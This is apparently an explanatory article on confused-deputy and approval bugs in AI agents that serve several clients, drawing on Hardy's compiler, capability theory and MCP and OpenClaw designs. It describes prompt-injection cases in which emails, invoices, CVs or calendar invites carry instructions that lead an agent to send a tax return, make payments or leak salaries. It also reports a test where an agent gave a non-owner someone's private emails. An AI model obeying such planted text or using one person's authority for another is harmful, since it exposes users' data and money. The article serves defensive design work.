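# Confused-deputy and cross-session approval bugs in AI agents that run tools for several clients

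## Agents that run tools for several clients, and how they ask for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things like send mail, run a shell command or query a database. Many agents work for one person at one computer. Others run on a server, hold a single set of credentials, and take requests from a desktop app, a phone and a chat channel at the same time.

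Sharing an agent in this way saves people from connecting a mail account to each device separately, but it can also lead to mistakes about authority. One person's request may run with another person's rights. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program induced to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. A person's "yes" on one screen may also release an action somewhere else. Checking any action by such an agent means finding out whose authority it uses, what the approval behind it permits, and whether that approval still holds. The person or program whose authority an action uses is its principal.

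### Models, tools, clients and gateways

The model produces only text. Developers give it descriptions of the available tools, and to use one it writes a structured call with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a sample call to get_weather with one argument, the location New York, and a result that lists the temperature and sky conditions. The software carries out every action that affects the outside world, so checks on those actions have to happen there too.

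The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tool servers, which might offer access to files or a database. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application a person uses is the host. The host creates a separate client for each tool server, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The host also enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. Below, "client" refers more broadly to any program through which someone reaches the agent or a tool server, whether an MCP component, a phone app or a bot in a chat channel.

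MCP does not require applications to ask the user for approval in any particular way. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the call's inputs before sending them. Each product therefore builds its own approval mechanism, and the mistakes differ from product to product.

A gateway is a service that stands between several clients and the tools and holds the credentials the tools need. OpenClaw, software for running an AI assistant that people reach through chat apps, is built around one. In OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single long-running process maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, and the Mac app, the command line and the web interface all connect to that process. Each program presents a device identity when it connects. Someone has to approve each new device, except that the gateway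 can automatically approve a program on the same machine. Once approved, the device receives a token for later connections.

Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority to use them. OpenClaw supports a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other, on each gateway. It tells people who need protection from one another to run separate gateways, and it closes vulnerability reports that assume hostile users on a shared one.

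### Alice, Bob and a shared gateway

For example, Alice owns a gateway that holds a token for her mail account and can run shell commands on her workstation under her user name. Three clients connect to it: her laptop, her phone, and a bot in a team channel where her colleague Bob also writes. Bob is allowed to ask the agent about a project's status, but not to read Alice's mail or run commands on her machine.

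The gateway's credentials don't reflect that difference. The mail token works for any request the gateway attaches it to, and the shell runs any command the gateway passes on. Under OpenClaw's rule, this arrangement is sound if Alice would trust Bob with everything the agent can do. Team channels often include people she wouldn't trust that far, and then the gateway's software has to prevent Bob's requests from running with Alice's authority.

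### Tokens, consent and sessions

The gateway got its mail token through OAuth, the standard way for a user to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The gateway sends Alice's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, where she signs in and sees a page that names the program and lists the permissions it is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the gateway with a short-lived code. The gateway exchanges the code for an access token, a string it attaches to each later request to the mail service. Alice's agreement, called OAuth consent, gives one named client permission to access her account.

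A token also has an audience, the service for which the authorization server issued it. The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol requires servers to refuse tokens issued for anyone else, since otherwise a token for one service could open another. The audience check does not separate Alice from Bob, though. Alice gave her consent to the gateway, and the mail provider has no record of the phone, the laptop or the team channel behind it. (OAuth proxies, which connect many clients to an outside service under one client name, have a related problem with consent.)

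A session is a series of exchanges that software treats as belonging together, and a session ID is the string that marks them so that the software can match each new message to the right conversation. MCP had sessions until July 2026. Under the November 2025 revision, a client had to begin with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session ID (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). If it did, every later request had to carry that ID. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the session ID. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows the same search for "otters" in the old and new forms. The old form took a handshake and a second request with the ID attached, while the new one is a single self-contained request that any copy of the server can answer. A server that has to remember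 something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

Applications still keep their own chat sessions. OpenClaw gives each group chat a separate session but puts all direct messages into one shared session by default. It advises operators to separate direct messages if more than one person can write to the agent.

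Anyone who learns or guesses a session ID can send it, so it doesn't prove identity, even though normally only the participants have it. OpenClaw describes its session key as a "routing selector, not an authorization token", and MCP's guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. Both rules rest on an old distinction between authentication, which establishes who or what is calling, and authorization, which determines whether that caller may do a particular thing. A caller can pass the first check and still fail the second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents.

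### One command, from request to execution

Suppose Alice types on her laptop, "Delete the old build folder in the website project." She has set her gateway to ask before it runs any shell command. In OpenClaw she would have to turn this setting on, because the default for a single trusted operator is to run commands on the host without a prompt.

The laptop has presented its device token on the connection that carries the message, so the gateway has good reason to believe the message came from Alice, or at least from someone using her laptop. For a message from the team channel, the gateway would have to rely on the sender account that the chat service reports. In both cases, the sender's identity is clearest when the message arrives.

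The gateway then finds the session and adds the message to the text the model reads. This is the first point where the sender's identity can get lost. If Alice has asked the agent to read her mail or summarize the team channel, that text may contain her own messages, Bob's messages and the body of a stranger's email in one sequence. The gateway can label each with a name, but the labels are also text, and the model may attribute a sentence to the wrong person. It may also act on a sentence in the email as if Alice had typed it. This is called prompt injection, where the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction.

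Next the model writes a call to the shell tool, with the command as its argument. The call need not include any information about the person who requested it. MCP requires client information with every request, but in the published example this is the name and version of a program, "my-app" 1.0. The receiving service usually identifies the requester from the credential sent with the call, and the credential stored on this gateway is Alice's no matter who wrote the message.

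Before running the command, the gateway compares it with its policy, finds that it needs an answer, and holds it. It stores an approval record and sends out an approval request. TanStack's *Tool Approval Flow*, written for a different software toolkit, has the same sequence: the model calls the tool, execution pauses, the user approves or denies, the tool runs or the software cancels it, and the conversation continues with the result. In OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the gateway broadcasts the request to the connected operator clients. An operator can also have requests forwarded to a chat, where OpenClaw accepts a typed reply with the request's ID and one of three decisions: allow once, allow always, or deny. (An MCP server can pause a call for an answer too, and may then give the client an opaque value, requestState, to send back with it.)

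Alice reads the command on her phone and taps "allow once". The gateway receives an approval response containing an ID and a decision. It now has to establish who sent the response, separately from who made the original request, because the two can be different people on different devices. If the question also appeared in the team channel, Bob could reply there. OpenClaw does not treat being in the chat as a right to answer. On Telegram, for example, everyone in a topic may see the prompt, but the gateway accepts a decision only from user IDs on its list of approvers. For programs that connect to the gateway directly, OpenClaw uses a set of permissions and reserves one, operator.approvals, for the approval functions. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes these permissions as guardrails inside one trusted group, not as a barrier between hostile users.

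The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests, according to the product developer Vivek Vuppala in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. He thinks a signed-in session may be enough proof for routine requests, but riskier ones should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey.

After receiving the answer, the gateway passes the command to the shell. When an approved command will run on a paired device, OpenClaw's gateway sends the version it stored with the request and ignores later edits. It rejects the run if the caller has since changed the command, the working folder, the agent or the session.

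The operating system then starts the command under Alice's user name. If the action had been an email, the mail provider would have received a valid token for Alice's account. In neither case does the receiving system get any information about who requested or approved the action. Vuppala describes the same problem in a company whose assistant works through a shared administrator account. The log shows a service account, and when someone later asks why a person can see certain data, there is no record of who wanted that person to have access. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of parties involved, because the actor that chooses an action, the user who requested it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. In the example, these are the model, Alice, the gateway and the operating system. Only the gateway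 communicates with all the others, so if it does not record how they are connected, the operating system's log will not show it.

### The approval record

An approval record is what the system stores about an approval. A full record has six fields: who asked, who answered, for which action, where, until when, and for how many uses. The record for Alice's command could read as follows.

| Field | Entry | What can happen if the gateway does not check it |
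|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Alice, signed in on her laptop | A request from Bob runs as if it were hers |
| Who answered | Alice, signed in on her phone | Anyone who can see the question can release the command |
| Which action | Delete the folder "build-old", under the user name alice | A different command runs on the same "yes" |
| Where | Her workstation, in the website project; requested in the laptop's chat session | The "yes" counts on another machine or in another chat |
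| Until when | Answer by 14:30, start by 14:35 | A late answer deletes a folder that is back in use |
| How many uses | One | The same "yes" releases the command again tomorrow |

The two names and the user account show whose authority is in use. The action and the place define what the approval permits, and the deadline and the count determine whether it is still valid. The deadline includes two time limits, one for answering the request and one for starting the command after the answer. OpenClaw sets the first to 30 minutes by default.

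Storing these facts helps only if the gateway compares them with the action that is about to run and refuses the action if any fact differs. Tying an approval to particular facts in this way is called binding.

Real records tend to cover some of the fields and leave out others. Vuppala describes an invented employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for access to a dashboard. Once she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single action she has allowed, which is to submit one request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent does not use it, and the request system accepts it only once. This limit applies to requests created, so if the system saves the request but its reply gets lost, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates no second request.

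OpenClaw's "allow always" records much less. The sample entry in its documentation is listed under an agent's name and contains a pattern for the program's location, the text of the command the user approved, and details of the entry's last use. It doesn't record who approved the command, and it has no end date or limit on uses. This is consistent with OpenClaw's statement that its approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution and do not separate one user from another. Such an entry may be enough if Alice is the only user. Once the gateway also accepts tool requests from Bob, her standing permission also covers his requests, because the entry belongs to the agent they share.

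## The confused deputy problem

A gateway can run Bob's request with Alice's rights even when every part of it works as its developers intended. Norm Hardy named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

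### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler stored in a system directory named SYSX. They ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could also name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a file, (SYSX)STAT. Ordinary customers could not write to SYSX, the compiler's directory, so the programmers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file there. That directory also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information.

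The accident went as follows:

1. A customer who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. Because of the license, it could.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information and destroyed it.

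The system correctly determined that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but it never checked whether the customer was.

Hardy considers three checks that could be added to the compiler, but all of them rely on the file name, which doesn't contain the customer's access rights. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want the output there. The programmer who wrote the output code also couldn't have included this check, since the name SYSX didn't exist yet. Finally, the compiler could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but then the programmers would have to change the compiler every time someone put another sensitive file in the directory.

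Taking away the compiler's license doesn't work either, because the compiler needs it to record statistics. A narrower license, for (SYSX)STAT alone, would protect the billing file, but a customer could still name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who want to try their own solution that it must protect (SYSX)STAT too.

In his view, the output code was correct when the programmer wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the license. Before then, the compiler had opened files with only the customer's authority. Afterwards it had authority from both the customer and the license, and it could not specify to the operating system which one to use. To notice the error in advance, the programmers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

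Tymshare fixed the compiler by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now open the debugging file with the customer's authority alone, so a request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail. But some other programs needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The general rule for opening a file also became hard to manage. Each new permission made some previously safe program unsafe, and each new restriction broke a program that people were using properly. The rule had fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote it down.

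### Ambient authority and capabilities

The license gave the compiler ambient authority, which applies automatically to whatever a program names, without the program specifying which right it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for the people allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks for a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails.

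Hardy's alternative was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Unix has something close to this in the file descriptor, a number that a program receives when it opens a file and then uses to read and write it. If the program passes an open descriptor to a second program, the second program can use the file without knowing its name or having permission to open it.

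With capabilities, Tymshare would install the compiler with a capability to the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to a file instead of typing a name. The compiler would use Tymshare's capability for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to it, and knowing its name wouldn't help because the compiler would no longer accept names. Someone with proper access to SYSX could still send output there, which the check on directory names would have prevented.

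Most systems instead use access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Miller and colleagues argue that these lists differ from capabilities in how programs refer to files. They say a common comparison leaves this out by treating lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same table, with users down the side and files across the top. In that table, an access control list is one column and a user's set of capabilities is one row. A system with lists needs file names that are separate from the rights, so anyone can pass along the name of a file they can't open. In a capability system of the kind they defend, passing a reference to a file also passes the right to use it. They call this property "no designation without authority" and think no system based on access control lists can have it.

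Hardy also reports that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, although he had feared they would fill up the storage. He gives no measurements, and he was writing as senior architect at Key Logic, which offered a capability system called KeyKOS.

### A formal condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem as a condition on permissions. They describe a system as a graph whose points are users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. R is the set of permitted connections, so (Alice, calendar) ∈ R means that Alice may access the calendar. Suppose a signed-in user starts a task, and the agent takes an action that accesses some target. The agent is a confused deputy if

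(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user has no right to the target, the agent does, and the agent accesses it for the user anyway.

Their example is an employee who asks a company's agent, "show me all employee salaries." The employee has signed in, so the agent knows who is asking. The graph has no connection from the employee to the human resources database, but it has one from the agent, which needs the database for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, both parts of the condition hold. It should use the employee's permissions instead, and the query would then fail. Tymshare's compiler should likewise have used the customer's permissions to open the debugging file.

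Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure of "source authorization", their rule that an agent should only follow instructions from authorized sources. But their formal version of the rule only tests whether the source is authenticated, which the employee is, so this case doesn't seem to violate it. Their "data isolation" rule fits the case better. It lets information move only along the permitted connections in a graph, so it would stop the salaries from reaching the employee if the graph has no connection for that flow.

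The condition correctly flags Hardy's accident, since the customer couldn't write to the billing file but the compiler could, and did. But it also flags the compiler's normal work. Customers had no right to write to the statistics file either, and the compiler wrote to it on every run, as Tymshare intended. Many useful services do things for people that those people can't do directly. For instance, if Bob asks for the project's status, Alice's agent might look it up in a tracker that Bob can't open, and Alice may be happy with that.

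The two files differ in who designated them. The customer designated the billing file, while Tymshare's programmers designated the statistics file. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion among people who work on capabilities, Karp (2026) says that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else."

### When the user has the right and an outsider chooses the action

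The condition also misses some cases. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarize her new mail. In one message, a stranger instructs the agent to send him her tax return, and the agent does it. This is prompt injection, the usual way to mislead an agent. Alice is allowed to read her own tax return, so (Alice, tax return) ∈ R. The first part of the condition is therefore false, and the agent doesn't count as a confused deputy.

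The framework as a whole covers this case under other names. The case is an indirect prompt injection, which Siu and colleagues define as an action that an unauthenticated source commanded and that doesn't serve the user's task. It also violates data isolation if the stranger isn't allowed to access the file.

Still, the case looks a lot like Hardy's. Both parts of the condition hold if we apply it to the stranger instead of Alice, since he has no right to the tax return and the agent does. He also designated the file, so the case fits Karp's definition. The condition misses the case because it only covers the rights of the person who started the task. That person was also the attacker at Tymshare, but here Alice started the task and the stranger is the attacker.

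Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give a definition that avoids this assumption. They start with an adversary, whoever that is, and the set of things the adversary would like to overwrite. For each thing in the set, a program is safe if at least one of two statements is true:

- The final content is the same whatever the adversary does.
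- The adversary could have written that content there directly.

The program is open to a confused deputy attack if an attacker can affect what it writes to anything in the set but can't write there himself. The definition covers writing and not reading, but sending an email can be treated as writing to an outbox. The stranger's message affects what goes into Alice's outbox, and he can't put anything there himself, so this counts as an attack.

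Such a broad definition is a problem because outsiders often have a proper influence on what an agent does. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but the agent should still follow it. Or suppose Alice asks her agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The supplier chose the amount and account number and has no right to move her money, but she wants the agent to make that payment.

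Rajani and colleagues had the same problem with the billing file. A customer who submits a longer program gets a larger bill, and so has some legitimate influence on a file that only the compiler may write. The researchers let the programmer mark such a step as "endorsed", meaning that the deputy acts on the other party's input on purpose, and their revised definition excludes endorsed steps. With an agent, someone would have to decide which influences Alice has endorsed, and permissions alone don't determine that. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that judges whether an action serves the user's task, but acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it.

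Even a perfect judgment of this kind might not be enough, as an example from Siu and colleagues shows. A user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients. Text on the recipe website says to use the payment method ending in 9876, and the assistant does so. The purchase serves the task, but Siu and colleagues consider it a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. Yet their final formula for a secure action accepts instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the action serves the task, so its source rule would allow the purchase. Karp's definition would cover this case because the website designated the card.

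It seems best to count the case of Alice's tax return as a confused deputy problem. The stranger, like Tymshare's customer, used a program's authority to do something he had no authority to do himself. The narrower condition is still useful because software can test for it using a list of permissions. But a developer who treated it as the whole definition would check only whether Alice may read the file, and the agent would then send it.

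### Forged web requests, stolen credentials and impersonation

The web browser is the most familiar confused deputy. When Alice signs in to her bank, the bank's site gives her browser a cookie, a short string that identifies her on later requests. The W3C, the web's standards body, explains that browsers traditionally attached a site's cookies to every request to that site, no matter who caused the request. If Alice then opens an attacker's page, the page can make her browser send the bank a transfer request, and the browser adds her cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. In *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, Schneier attributes the problem to websites verifying that a request came from an authorized user's browser, but not that the user made it.

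West and Goodwin (2016), in *draft-west-first-party-cookies*, describe cookies as a form of ambient authority. They propose letting sites mark a cookie as "same-site", so that the browser leaves it off requests from other sites. They also point out that the attacker doesn't need to know what the cookie contains, which is the main difference from stolen credentials. A thief can use a stolen credential from his own computer until someone cancels it. Replacing the victim's cookie wouldn't stop a forged request, because the victim's browser would attach the new one too.

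In impersonation, a system gets the caller's identity wrong. Tymshare's operating system identified the caller correctly, since the compiler was the program asking for the file. Ordinary privilege escalation gives the attacker new rights of his own, for example when a software bug makes him an administrator. In a confused deputy attack, his own rights stay the same, and he depends on the deputy for every action. Rajani and colleagues still count these attacks as a kind of privilege escalation, which is reasonable because the attacker achieves something he wasn't allowed to do.

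Bob could get at Alice's mail in any of these ways:

| Attack | What Bob does | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Copies the mail token from the gateway and uses it on his own computer | Canceling the token |
| Impersonation | Sends a request that the gateway attributes to Alice | Better proof of who is calling |
| Ordinary privilege escalation | Uses a bug to become an administrator of the gateway | Fixing the bug and removing the role |
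| Confused deputy | Asks for her mail under his own name, and the gateway uses her token | Checking the request against Bob's rights |

In *ACLs Don't*, Close (2009) blames cross-site request forgery on access control lists themselves. He argues that they can't make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because information needed for the decision gets lost as messages pass from one principal to the next. The bank can look up what Alice may do, but the request doesn't show that another site caused it. MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses defines *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* similarly, as a product forwarding a request without preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source.

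### Do capabilities remove the problem?

Hardy wrote that the accident convinced him capabilities were necessary. The argument that they prevent confused deputies, which Miller and colleagues develop in more detail, has roughly these premises:

1. In a confused deputy attack, one party designates a resource and the deputy uses another party's authority to access it.
2. In a capability system, the only way to designate a resource is to present a capability to it, so the authority always comes with the designation.
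3. Nobody can forge a capability, so attackers can only present the ones they have.
4. The deputy uses each capability only for the purpose for which it received it.

If all of this is true, an attacker can only direct the deputy to resources that the attacker could have used anyway.

In most capability systems, the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't forge one. In others, a capability is a secret string of bits, and anyone who obtains the string can use it.

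Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a deputy can misuse the capabilities it holds. They imagine someone who tries every key on a ring until one opens a locked door. This person can still be a confused deputy, even though each key is separate. To prevent this, they propose that the holder label each key with its purpose on receiving it. In their simplified version of Hardy's story, the compiler writes the billing file. It holds one key to that file for billing and takes another key from the customer for the debugging output. As long as it never uses the billing key for debugging, the customer can't make it overwrite the file.

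William Leslie raised a more direct objection in July 2026, when Karp asked on the mailing list whether anyone had proved that a confused deputy is impossible in a capability system. Leslie replied that it is possible, because a deputy can put its capabilities in a map (a lookup table) and let the client choose one. Suppose Alice's gateway keeps a capability to her mailbox under the name "mail" and one to the project tracker under "tracker". Bob sends the word "mail", and the gateway looks up the capability and uses it. The gateway uses capabilities internally, but its clients use names, so Bob can designate the mailbox without having a capability to it. An agent whose model picks tools by writing their names has the same weakness, unless the software limits the choice to tools the requester may use.

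Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered that a deputy is safe if it designates resources only with capabilities. That condition rules out Leslie's table. But Miller called it a severe restriction and said that many normal deputies don't meet it, even in capability systems. He thinks most of those are safe anyway, though this argument can't prove it. As an informal heuristic, he suggested that a deputy is probably safe if it doesn't engage in rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to get authority that none of them gives alone. This heuristic can guide code review, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

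Rajani and colleagues reject the assumption that the attacker always designates the resource. They prove that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference, as in Hardy's case, but not attacks in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what the deputy writes to the resource. In one of their examples, a web server copies a visitor's input into a protected database. The visitor controls what the server writes without choosing the database or presenting a capability for it.

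They also show that capabilities prevent every attack that meets their definition as long as privileged code, outside endorsed steps, never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to overwrite but can't write to directly. They say this restriction is so strong that it makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler would violate it just by holding a capability to the statistics file, if an attacker wanted to change the statistics and the programmer hadn't endorsed that step.

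Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. The web server is a confused deputy under the definition of Rajani and colleagues, but not under Karp's, because the visitor didn't designate a resource. The two sides' results don't contradict each other. Capabilities can stop an attacker from choosing which resource a deputy uses, if the deputy accepts only capabilities. They don't control what the deputy writes to a resource it is supposed to use. For example, a capability to Alice's outbox would let the agent send mail for her, but it wouldn't keep a stranger's text out of the messages.

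Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking, where the system labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it and refuses to write low-trust values to protected places. A faster version tracks only direct copying and still needs some restrictions on programs. The full version also tracks influence through the program's "if" statements and loops. It prevents every attack under their definition but runs more slowly. Their proof is for a very small programming language in which all these influences are visible. For a language model, as Siu and colleagues point out, the system would have to infer from the workings of a neural network which inputs led to an action.

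## How an AI agent becomes a confused deputy

Hardy's compiler made the same mistake every time a customer named the billing file, so Tymshare's programmers could fix it once they understood it. An AI agent can misuse its authority in a similar way, but Surapani and colleagues identify three differences. The agent's choice of action depends on its prompt and partly on chance. The attacker's request can arrive inside an email or a document instead of as an explicit command. The authority behind the action passes through several people, programs and services.

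Tests are less informative because an agent's behavior is partly random. It may ignore a malicious email fifty times and then obey it, or obey a reworded version. Developers also have no faulty line of code to correct, because the decision depends on the whole model and all the text it has received.

The mixing of requests and data has no close parallel in older software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection. In that attack, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text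 from all the text so far, no matter who wrote it. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter's program uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

### The invoice example

Surapani and colleagues show how authority can go astray between several programs. With Alice as the user, their example goes as follows:

1. Alice asks her agent to summarize the invoices in her inbox, which only requires reading.
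2. The agent reads a message that contains text from a stranger.
3. The text requests something else, such as a payment.
4. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms that the credential is genuine. It can't tell that the request came from an email, or that Alice had only asked for a summary.

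The read-only limit disappears at step 4; until then, the agent has only read Alice's mail, as she asked. The finance agent then receives a request from a program it normally works for, and paying invoices is its job. The tool and the payment service also do what their developers intended, much as Tymshare's operating system did when it checked the compiler's license.

But step 4 can lose a limit only if one exists, and Alice's sentence didn't state one. "Summarize" implies that the agent should only read, but software can't check an implication. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a record of the operations, objects and recipients a task permits, how long it may run and how far the agent may delegate it. If the gateway had created one at step 1 and sent it along at step 4, the payment tool could have refused the request. Delegation tokens are one way to carry such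 a record. If a single agent had both the mail tool and the payment tool, there would be no handover, and without an envelope the limit would exist only in the model's interpretation of Alice's sentence.

### A direct request and a planted instruction

In the invoice example, Alice is allowed to make payments from her account, but a stranger chooses one for her. We can call this a planted instruction. An agent can also become a confused deputy through a direct request, where a less privileged user asks for something the agent can access but the user can't.

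In a direct request, Bob writes in the team channel, "What did Alice's bank say in its last email?" and the agent looks it up with Alice's token. Okta, an identity software company, retells a similar scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a Slack channel under his own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget, the agent posts material that includes executive salaries. The permission check succeeds because the officer is allowed to read those files, but everyone in the channel can now see the salaries, including the chief executive's.

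That scenario is invented, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers gave an agent access to emails containing sensitive personal information that nobody had marked as secret. Someone other than the owner asked the agent about the emails, then requested the full text and a summary of each. The agent supplied them without removing the owner's personal details. The person needed no technical trick, though we can't infer from a single case how often agents do this.

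The simplest defense against a direct request is to check whether the requester may use the resource. The gateway can identify the message as coming from Bob's account and refuse to attach Alice's mail token. This check applies the formal condition from the previous section, so it also misses the stranger's email that asks for Alice's tax return.

Some designs leave the permission lookup to the model. In one test in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the prompt names a protected resource, lists the users who may have it and tells the model to reject everyone else. The test counts leaks to unauthorized users separately from deliveries to authorized ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everyone. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model follows access rules, but for a real gateway, checking the requester against the list in ordinary code seems better, because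 a user's arguments can't change the result.

Okta recommends checking the recipients' permissions as well. Before fetching any data, the system would check what each person who will see the answer is allowed to read, and fetch only what all of them can read. In the Slack channel, the agent would then never retrieve the salaries. Okta sells products for this and reports no test of how well the approach works. One guest with limited access could also leave the agent with very little data for answering anyone in the channel.

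A recipient check can also stop planted instructions if it covers outgoing email. The stranger has no right to Alice's tax return, so the gateway would refuse to send it to him. It would also refuse to send it to her accountant, who has no right to it until Alice shares it, so she would need a way to authorize exceptions.

Another option is to track where a request came from. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. The task's record permits only reading that week's calendar. The system allows the calendar lookup but denies the salary lookup, because the personnel database is outside the task and the request came from untrusted text. It denies the email for similar reasons. The system can deny both without recognizing the invitation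 as malicious. The example is a design on paper, and it assumes that the system can tell which text led the model to propose each call.

| Check | Bob asks for Alice's mail | A stranger's email tells Alice's agent to send him her tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Is the requester who he or she claims to be? | Doesn't stop it: he is Bob | Doesn't stop it: she is Alice |
| May the requester use this resource? | Stops it | Doesn't stop it: Alice may |
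| May every recipient see the result? | Stops it | Stops it if the check covers outgoing mail, but also blocks her accountant |
| Is the action part of the task? | Doesn't stop it: reading the mail is Bob's task | Stops it if the gateway recorded the task's limits |
| Did untrusted text lead to the action? | Doesn't stop it if the gateway trusts Bob's messages as instructions | Stops it if the system traced the text correctly |

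No single check in the table covers both cases without a condition or a drawback, so a shared agent probably needs at least two. Where the checks run also matters. In the calendar example, a filter next to the model has the proposed recipient but may have no record that the address came from an invitation. A wrapper around the email tool can restrict recipients to people inside the company, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted to send. The mail service has only a valid token and an outside address, so it must either allow or block all such messages. The software that coordinates the task has the full history, but another agent might call the email tool without going through it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several of these points.

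### Capability gates and authorization

Many developers start with the simpler measure of limiting an agent's tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls this "capability gating" and argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that it leaves the main decision to the model. "Capability" here means something the agent can do, not one of Hardy's unforgeable references.

A capability gate determines which tools the model can call. Authorization, as used here, determines whether a particular call may run, given its argument values, principal and session. Suppose the gate lets an agent use a refund tool, and a format check confirms that the amount is a number and the account is a string. Neither checks whether the account belongs to a customer or a thief. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes finer permissions for agents, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event. The user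 has to give it the whole calendar interface, which may also let it read and change every other event.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of fixed versions of three widely available toolkits for building agents. He wanted to know whether, by default, the software checks the argument values against a policy after the model writes a call, and refuses the call if the check fails.

| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What happens next |
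|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right format | The tool runs. Developers can add a step for human approval |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | The tool runs with the model's arguments. If it doesn't exist, the model gets an error message |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, for payments | That the action is on a fixed list and within the limits of the account key | The toolkit forwards the model's values for the amount, customer and other details |

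All three had a capability gate, but none checked values in this way by default. He doesn't present this as a vulnerability in the toolkits, because their documented designs leave authorization to the developers who use them. He also didn't examine Stripe's remote server, which may perform its own checks.

To confirm the finding, he built a mock merchant system with tools for issuing refunds and changing the account that receives payouts. To remove chance from the test, he wrote a fixed model output containing a call to switch the payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. His own program, ScopeGate, blocked the identical call.

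ScopeGate stands between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. It runs four checks, and refuses the call if any of them fails or causes an error:

- The tool appears in the operator's policy.
- Every argument that the policy restricts has a permitted value, such as an account on the merchant's verified list.
- An amount of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
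- A call that needs protection against accidental repetition comes with an identifier from trusted software, which a payment service can use to recognize a duplicate.

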